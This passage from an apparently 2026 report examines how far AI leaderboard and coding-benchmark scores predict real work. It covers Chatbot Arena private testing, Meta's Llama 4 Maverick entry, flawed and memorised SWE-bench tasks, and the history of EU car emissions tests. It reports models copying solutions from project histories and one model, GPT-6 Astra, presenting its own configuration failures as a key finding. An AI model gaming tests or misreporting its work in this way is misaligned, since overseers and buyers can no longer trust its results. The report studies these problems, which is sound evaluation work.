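Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that serves its own model through the Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models with published weights received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

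LMArena said open models' real share was 40.9%, and that the paper's 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama. The dispute seems to be mostly about how to label open models, since the paper's two groups of them add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Chatbot Arena also shows some models more often than others. On the busiest days in the researchers' sample, one model from OpenAI and one from Google each appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded 3.4%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. The OpenAI figure comes from only 100 battles on the day after GPT-4.5's launch, when LMArena needed votes for it, but Google's model, "enigma", was unreleased.

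To find out what this data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same amount of material, with different shares of it from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a list of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested them on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU:

| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
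|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a machine judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a gain of that size on the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings, but that figure describes models in general and may be lower for a model trained on Arena data.

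The training could have helped in two ways. Some Arena prompts repeat, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's prompts has a few of the next month's. The model may also have learned what kind of answer people like in a chat, which is closer to practice than to contamination. The flat MMLU scores show that the training added no academic knowledge, but they don't measure whether the answers became more useful to people outside the Arena.

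Singh and colleagues also criticise how the Arena retires models. They found that 205 of the 243 public models were almost inactive in March and April 2025, although the organisers listed only 47 as retired. Among open models, 88% to 89% were almost inactive, compared with 80% of the others.

A retired model's score is based on the prompts people submitted before it was retired, and the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

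### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can reasonably defend private testing as a way to release the version that voters prefer, but only if they release that version, which Meta did not do in April 2025.

Meta launched Llama 4 that month with several benchmark results, including an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model. A reader of the newsletter thezvi pointed out that the announcement credited this score to an "experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model they could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that the two models were different.

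LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these, the model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

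The organisers then added the version Meta had released. It ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and AINews reported that it placed below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta told reporters that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and heise online noted that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, spoke more bluntly of fudged results.

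Luck with votes probably played a small part in the fall from 2nd to 32nd place, because it accounts for only a dozen points or so. Most of the fall must have come from the two entries being different models, one of which Meta had tuned to appeal to voters. The 27 private tests may have helped Meta learn what voters liked, but nobody outside Meta and Chatbot Arena knows what the private versions scored or whether the ranked one was the best of them. Some may have been versions of other Llama 4 models.

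This case is worse for a buyer than ordinary selective submission. When a company tests 27 assistants and delivers the best one, the buyer at least gets the assistant that was tested. A buyer who picked Maverick for its second place would have received a different model from the one that was ranked.

### The Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which the organisers last updated on 30 April 2026:

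| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it | The Arena gives the results of private tests to the developer only, and the developer can withdraw a version during the test |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple versions, as far as the system has room |
| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No quotas; the Arena may retire models that are unavailable, out of date or clearly worse value |
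| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty about the scores | Public models mostly get equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List all retired models | The Arena publishes a list |

LMArena still allows selective submission but has tried to limit its effect. In 2025 it promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the broader 2026 rules, any model that went through anonymous testing has a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough new votes, although the rules don't say how many are enough.

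New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score because they are cast after the developer has chosen which version to use. How fast this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If luck had added about 13 points to a model's score when it was chosen after 3,000 votes, and the Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 8 of those points remain. If the Arena used only the new votes, none of them would remain. The real differences between versions remain in either case.

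The rules also address the Maverick problem by now letting a developer list an unreleased model early only if it confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and the Arena publishes the result. The rule about identical models may be the most useful change for buyers, since only that rule links a score to a product.

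The Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and Contrary Research now profiles it as a business that had collected over 3.5 million votes by September 2025. It has reasons to keep private testing. Unreleased models attract visitors, and LMArena has argued that testing them lets the public influence AI development. Developers get private scores, and the Arena shares conversation data with them to help improve their models. A rule that made every failed version public might drive away the companies whose models people come to see. Cohere would gain from rules that limited its larger rivals.

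LMArena promised in its later *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. With those votes, outsiders can recalculate the scores and settle some of the disagreement without trusting either side. But the release doesn't include votes on versions that developers tested and dropped.

### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Outsiders can't count the dropped versions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead take a published lead over a rival and ask how many versions the developer could have tried in secret before the lead stopped being convincing.

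The developer's lead over a rival, z, is the gap between their scores divided by the gap's standard error. If the developer tested only one version and it was no better than the rival, z would exceed 1.645 only 5% of the time. The more versions the developer tests, the larger z must be to give equally strong evidence that the chosen version is better than the rival. How much larger depends on how similar the versions are.

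As with the ImageNet models, similar versions give a developer fewer chances of a lucky score on a fixed test. Yang and Chen scale every score to have a variance of 1 and write ρ for the correlation between the scores of any two versions. If none of the k versions is truly better or worse than the rival, the chance that the best of them leads by more than m is:

P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

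G is the luck that affects every version's lead equally, including the rival's luck, and E averages over it. The rest of the argument is the same as for the best of N, except that selection can only use the versions' separate luck, which has variance 1 − ρ. As ρ approaches 1, that separate luck disappears and extra tries no longer help.

For 27 hidden versions, and a correlation of 0.5 between each version and the rival, the required lead is:

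| Correlation between versions | z needed | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2.90 | 27 |
| At least 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| At least 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| At least 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| At least 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

The correlation used must be the lowest between any two versions. If a developer tests 26 near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation is high, but the different model still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score.

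The correlation is hard to estimate because it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted and what the questions are taken to sample. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. Over all the questions together, the correlation was about 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying weights each benchmark equally, and shorter tests are noisier, so GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the random variation in the combined score. The versions' results differed much more on GSM8K, and the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. An auditor therefore has to decide what population the questions represent before the correlation can be interpreted.

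Similarity between versions of a model limits score inflation much less on the Arena than on a fixed test, because each version gets its own visitors and votes instead of the same list of questions. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public battles and found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same developer. They treat this result as an illustration, since the way the scores are calculated pushes the correlations down slightly. But it suggests that each hidden version on the Arena counts for nearly a full extra try, so 27 tries there would inflate a score more than 27 tries on a fixed test with the same standard error.

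Yang and Chen then checked an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to pass the ordinary test, even assuming its developer had tried only one version. The median z was 0.17, about a tenth of what the test requires.

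Only three leads were therefore large enough for hidden testing to matter. The third-placed model's lead, with a z of 1.81, is no longer convincing if its developer tried three or more versions. The top model's lead, with a z of 2.61, remains convincing with up to 17 hidden versions if their correlation is at least 0.56, but with only up to 8 after a stricter allowance for uncertainty in the inputs. The second-placed model's lead, with a z of 3.26, remains convincing with 27 versions, whatever their correlation.

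A lead that fails the test may still be real, because small differences in quality are hard to detect. The audit also compares only neighbouring models in the ranking, and a model 50 places higher may well be clearly better. The method assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it does not apply if a developer builds new versions in response to its scores. That limits its use for a case like Meta's, where nobody has published how the 27 versions were developed.

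The benefits agency could still use the result when it compares suppliers. On a crowded leaderboard, a one-place difference is no reason to prefer either supplier, whatever they tested privately. In Yang and Chen's analysis of the Arena votes, the experimental Llama 4 model ranked in the top ten, but its lead over the next model had a z-score of only 1.0. That lead would have been unconvincing even if Meta had tested no other models.

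## How well do public scores predict performance on real work?

Public scores are easiest to compare with real work in coding, because AI developers have quoted SWE-bench results at most major launches since 2024, and auditors and working programmers have since re-examined the same tasks. Outside benchmark scores have also become a routine part of choosing a model, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

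A score might predict what share of real jobs a model will do properly, or only which of two models will do more of them properly. The benefits agency needs to know the share to enforce its 5% limit, but the ranking would be enough to choose between two suppliers.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

Every SWE-bench task comes from a problem that a programmer has already fixed in an open-source project. Someone reported the problem, the programmer proposed a change to the code (a pull request), and the project's maintainers merged it into the official version. The evaluator restores the code to its state before the change and gives the model only that code and the problem report.

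Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the rest pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Grading code repairs by running tests is easy and repeatable, but programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair. A different repair may work just as well and still fail the tests, for instance because it gives a new function another name.

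### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after reviewers had removed the tasks they considered faulty, and dropped it on 23 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the tests. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82:

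| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the report never mentions | 49 | A test for the code checker Pylint looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a repair that uses another name fails |
| The tests check extra features | 26 | A report about the maths library SymPy describes one problem, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | – |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The true share could be higher, because starting from failures was likely to reveal tests that reject good repairs but would have missed most of the tests that accept bad ones.

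OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and had it question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three (OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced some of the original repairs or task text. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of both the problem report and the repair, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. This is good evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how much this affected their scores.

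OpenAI had something to gain from retiring SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic's models had led for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI found the same problem in its own model, and Epoch AI, a research group with no model to sell, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### How errors in a test become requirements

A model that has seen the answers can pass even an unfair test. The hidden tests for one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, use a new setting called `edit_only`, although the problem report contains no explicit request for one. A repair that added a correctly working setting but named it `no_new_records` would fail those tests.

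GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail that was not in the report. Those are version numbers of Django, and the release notes for version 4.1, which were apparently in the model's training data, describe the setting. OpenAI gives this as an example of how GPT-5.2 could solve 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Knowing a popular toolkit's release notes is useful in programming, but it doesn't help with a new feature that a customer requests, because the release notes for that feature don't exist yet.

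If a buyer requires a minimum score on such a benchmark, these flaws affect which models qualify. Suppose a buyer requires 90% on SWE-bench Verified, or 450 of the 500 tasks. At most 418 tasks are free of the flaws that OpenAI found, so a model must pass at least 32 flawed tasks to qualify. A model that did exactly what each issue report asked, without guessing unstated names, might score only 83.6% and lose the contract to a model that had memorized the answers.

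According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Even if the model passed all the other tasks, it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some names from the conventions in the surrounding code, and some of the tasks may be easier to pass than the reviewers thought. It could also have remembered some answers. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic's checks on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised.

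The agency's test could have the same flaw. If the answer key for one of its 500 cases listed a fact that was missing from the case file, a supplier could get that letter right only by knowing the key or guessing correctly.

### The replacement lasted five months

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice in July. By then, the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

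OpenAI's software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and put the number at 249. They did not review the other 445 tasks, so the real number of broken tasks may be higher.

Some of the tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% of the tasks on which a model could follow the instructions and still fail. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about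 75%, which is below the actual top score.

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history of changes. When the firm replaced it with another test, DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had 73.

Broken tasks can't explain the whole 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro. Even if the top models had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing them all, their scores would have risen by only 34 points. At least 23 points must have come from tasks that the reviewers did not call broken, and the real figure is probably much higher. Copied solutions may account for some of those points, but models have very likely also become better at programming.

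Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without labelling every task as sound or broken. Outsiders therefore can't remove the bad tasks and recalculate the scores.

### Would a maintainer accept the repair?

Even a fair test checks only part of what maintainers want from a repair. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed the tests, along with repairs written by people. METR did not tell them which were which. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

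To measure that inconsistency, METR used 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model attempts 100 tasks, and 60 of its repairs pass the tests but the maintainers accept 25, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives about 37, which reduces the gap to 23 points. METR's average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after.

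Maintainers rejected some repairs only because the code was untidy or ignored the project's style. They rejected others that had passed every test but damaged another part of the program or did not properly fix the reported problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would mostly have missed tests lenient enough to let such repairs through.

Test scores were also an imperfect guide to which model was better. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the study's 95 tasks, compared with 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted barely more of its repairs. GPT-5 passed 61, yet METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. That difference would matter to a buyer who had to maintain the code.

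Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. METR also found weak evidence that test scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but this result depended on which models it included.

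The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on how often the tests reject good repairs. METR's maintainers also reviewed some repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one task, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found unfair tests in most of the hard tasks they reviewed. The maintainers' standards may explain part of the difference, because a maintainer who rejects half of the repairs that pass the tests would probably also reject many that an unfair test had failed. METR's sample was also small and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

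### Private code, freelance projects and office work

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on private code licensed from businesses. The tasks, whose solutions aren't on the public internet, involve work such as billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, 38.8%. That figure is imprecise because there are only ten tasks, and the tasks may simply be harder than the repairs in SWE-bench.

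The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional and count it as a success if it is at least as good. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects. The results for Fable 5 and its close successor are therefore very different across four tests:

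| Test | Model | Work tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fable 5 | Repairs to public Python projects | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fable 5 | Longer changes to software projects | 80.3% |
| Real-SWE | Fable 5.1 | Changes to private business software | 38.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 | Complete freelance projects | 15.8% |

A buyer can't treat any of these numbers as the share of its own work that the model would do properly, unless that work closely resembles the test.

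Researchers at Epoch AI tried to measure that share for their own organisation, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. The researchers marked the results against the standards they apply to human staff.

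Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, which may be worse than having no report.

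A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

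With so few tasks, some of that gap could be luck. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so a 17-point gap would be a little more than two standard errors. That would be reasonable evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at Epoch's work, but the gap could be quite different at a benefits agency.

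Epoch's test may also understate progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score may stay low while staff hand over more of their work to models.

### Many benchmarks rise together

Low scores on real work don't mean that public scores are arbitrary. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, and the Capabilities Index relies on this. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, then chooses the values that best fit the known results:

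expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. When its ability is much higher, its expected score is close to 100%, and the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Harder benchmarks can still separate them, so the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. If results on different benchmarks were unrelated, a single ability number for each model would fit them badly.

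Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the index was still rising on trend in October. Some of that rise may come from contamination and practice, which can affect many benchmarks at once. But models have also improved on tasks for which they could have had little training. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year. The models have less information about this game than about its predecessor, which is nearly ten years old.

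Results on paid work have also risen. Import AI (2026) reports a first result of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 and a best result of 16.1% in July 2026, which is slightly higher than the Center for AI Safety's figure. The newer models had better supporting software, so the rise doesn't reflect the models alone. Still, it suggests that an AI agent could do about six times as many of these projects as nine months earlier.

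The models also ranked in the same order on freelance work as on public benchmarks. Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, by 15.8% to 6.3%. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* found Fable 5 ahead of the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro, by 80.3% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro but by only 2 points on the Capabilities Index. A buyer using any of these three measures would have chosen Fable 5, but the 2-point gap on the Capabilities Index would have given little idea of how large the difference was on freelance work.

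Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole job.

An overall ranking can also hide which model is better in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By late October, Epoch's overall scores for the two models had risen to 169 and 166, so each had changed by at least as much as the original two-point gap.

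The next version of Astra showed the same weakness in a separate test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. A company choosing a coding assistant would therefore have done better to use the coding scores than the overall ranking. GDPx would be less useful to the benefits agency because it deliberately leaves out government work.

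Large leads on several benchmarks seem to predict fairly well how models will rank on real work, especially when the benchmarks resemble the buyer's work. Leads of 2 or 3 points don't, and the agency can't use even a reliable ranking to estimate how many letters will be wrong.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors occur. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task repeated five times. The researchers' measure of reliability combines how consistent a model is, how well it handles changes such as rewording, and how well it predicts its own failures. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

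For the agency, consistency could matter as much as a few points of accuracy. If an assistant gets the same 10% of cases wrong every time, staff can learn to recognise those cases and write the letters themselves, but if it fails on different cases each time, they have to check everything. The Princeton researchers also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model on a customer-service benchmark. That would matter to an agency that asks claimants for money back, and an accuracy score wouldn't show it.

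### Same benchmark, different conditions

Launch announcements often compare scores from different tests with the same name. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at the announcements by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of September 2026. The companies had taken many of the figures for competing models from public leaderboards or each other. A company might therefore run its new model in the latest harness with the best settings, then compare the score with an older one that someone else obtained under worse conditions.

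Two of the benchmarks show how much the conditions can matter. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can use a computer, and AutomationBench gives it office tasks in small simulated companies. The published results for the same models were:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

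Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench in both Anthropic's and Meta's tables, but both models' scores are about twice as high in Meta's. If a contract required a score of 40%, both models would pass by Meta's figures and fail by Anthropic's. Marie thinks such large gaps probably come from differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring.

A model's score depends partly on how the test is run, even when the test is multiple-choice. In an Epoch AI study reported by The Decoder, the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs use different instructions and temperature settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that controls the agent changed scores by up to 11 points. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its version of that software in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500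 tasks, so its recent scores aren't strictly comparable with its older ones or with developers' scores.

Performance also depends on effort, the amount of computation a model spends on an answer, which is now adjustable in many models. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows each model at its best effort level. The agency might never pay for maximum effort on a routine renewal letter, in which case it would get weaker performance than the leaderboard shows. Zapier also leaves out a result for Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as a fallback, because it isn't directly comparable with the others.

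Developers could report the time and other resources a model used alongside its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports score and time for OSWorld 2.0, where Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives customers a better idea of what the product would be like to use, although the figures come from the company selling it.

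### Benchmarks that only the seller can run

Companies also quote internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. Ganhotra gives several examples from 2026. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It published no results for competitors' models and did not explain what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, headlined scores on its own CursorBench.

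Questions in a private benchmark are less likely to end up in training data by accident, and a company's engineers can learn a lot from a test that resembles their customers' work. But the company could run ten internal benchmarks and publish only the one with the largest gain, much as a developer can test ten models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score.

A customer can't use an Expert-SWE result to predict which model will do better on its work, because there are no competitors' scores to compare. The result is also a poor guide to how well the model will do, since 73.1% on an unknown set of tasks might be excellent or useless. The agency could learn more by giving two suppliers the same 50 new cases and having its own caseworkers mark the letters without knowing which supplier produced them.

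## What happened in other fields where a fixed test became an official requirement?

Hardly any AI benchmark has been a binding requirement long enough to show the effects over many years, but official tests of cars and schools have longer records. European regulators have long used a laboratory driving test to help decide which cars may go on sale, and American states have rewarded or penalised schools for their exam results. In both fields, researchers compared the official results with an independent measure of the same thing.

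### Europe's driving cycle

A car maker needs official permission, called type approval, to sell a new model in the European Union. Until 2017, the laboratory test for this was the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. A technician put the car on rollers and drove it through a set sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence every time made the results comparable, but it also let engineers know every acceleration in advance.

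In 2009, the EU set mandatory limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, with penalties for makers that exceeded them. Many member states also based car taxes on the official figures. The annual fall in official emissions then went from about 1% to about 3%, and car makers met the 2015 target two years early.

Much of this progress existed only in the laboratory. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries used on the road. Most of the data came from company fuel cards and from websites where drivers record how much they fill up. The cars emitted about 8% more than their official figures if they dated from 2001, and 39% more if they dated from 2017. Applying those gaps to the official averages gives a rough idea of what happened on the road:

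| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions (grams per km) | 170 | 119 | −30% |
| Gap between road and official figures | 8% | 39% | |
| Implied emissions on the road (grams per km) | 184 | 165 | −10% |

Only about a third of the officially reported reduction occurred in real driving. The average driver of a new car was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied.

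Tietge and colleagues found that driver behaviour couldn't explain why the gap between test and real-world fuel use grew, although fast driving can explain why a gap exists. The timing fits Goodhart pressure better. The gap widened faster after 2007, rose sharply when makers redesigned a model, and levelled off after 2015, when makers had met one target and the next was years away. It may also have levelled off because car makers had run out of loopholes, or because diesel cars, which had larger gaps, were losing market share.

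### Legal loopholes and Volkswagen's software

Most of the growth in the carbon dioxide gap seems to have come from tuning cars for the test and using flexibility in its rules. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that tolerances in the laboratory procedure accounted for more than half of the gap. Another study attributed more than a third of it to the settings for how much air and tyre resistance the rollers simulate. Car makers supplied these settings, and independent testers measured higher resistance. The two estimates may overlap, so they can't simply be added.

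Some of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road arose without any tricks. Technicians left the air conditioning off during the test, while drivers use it. Systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still do save fuel, but they save more in the test than on a typical journey.

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained illegal software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The software mainly affected nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, rather than carbon dioxide. Tietge and colleagues don't list it among the causes of the carbon dioxide gap. Without it, drivers would probably have found nearly the same difference between official and actual fuel consumption.

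### A better test, and a meter in every car

The EU began replacing the old cycle in 2017 with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). According to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024), the new test is longer, covers a greater distance at higher speeds and accounts for optional extras. It was partly a reaction to the Volkswagen scandal. Regulators also introduced a test on real roads, but it checks nitrogen oxides and does not set the official carbon dioxide figure.

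The new laboratory test removed most of the gap, which then began to grow again. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) tracks the change using data from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel use. Under the old test, the gap in this data peaked at around 37% for cars registered in 2016. Under the new test, earlier studies found a gap of about 8% for 2018 cars, and the latest analysis found 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023.

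Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the first official results in March 2024. Among cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. Using data from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues estimated an average gap for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The rise is uncertain because the 2023 data covered only 13% of new registrations of these cars.

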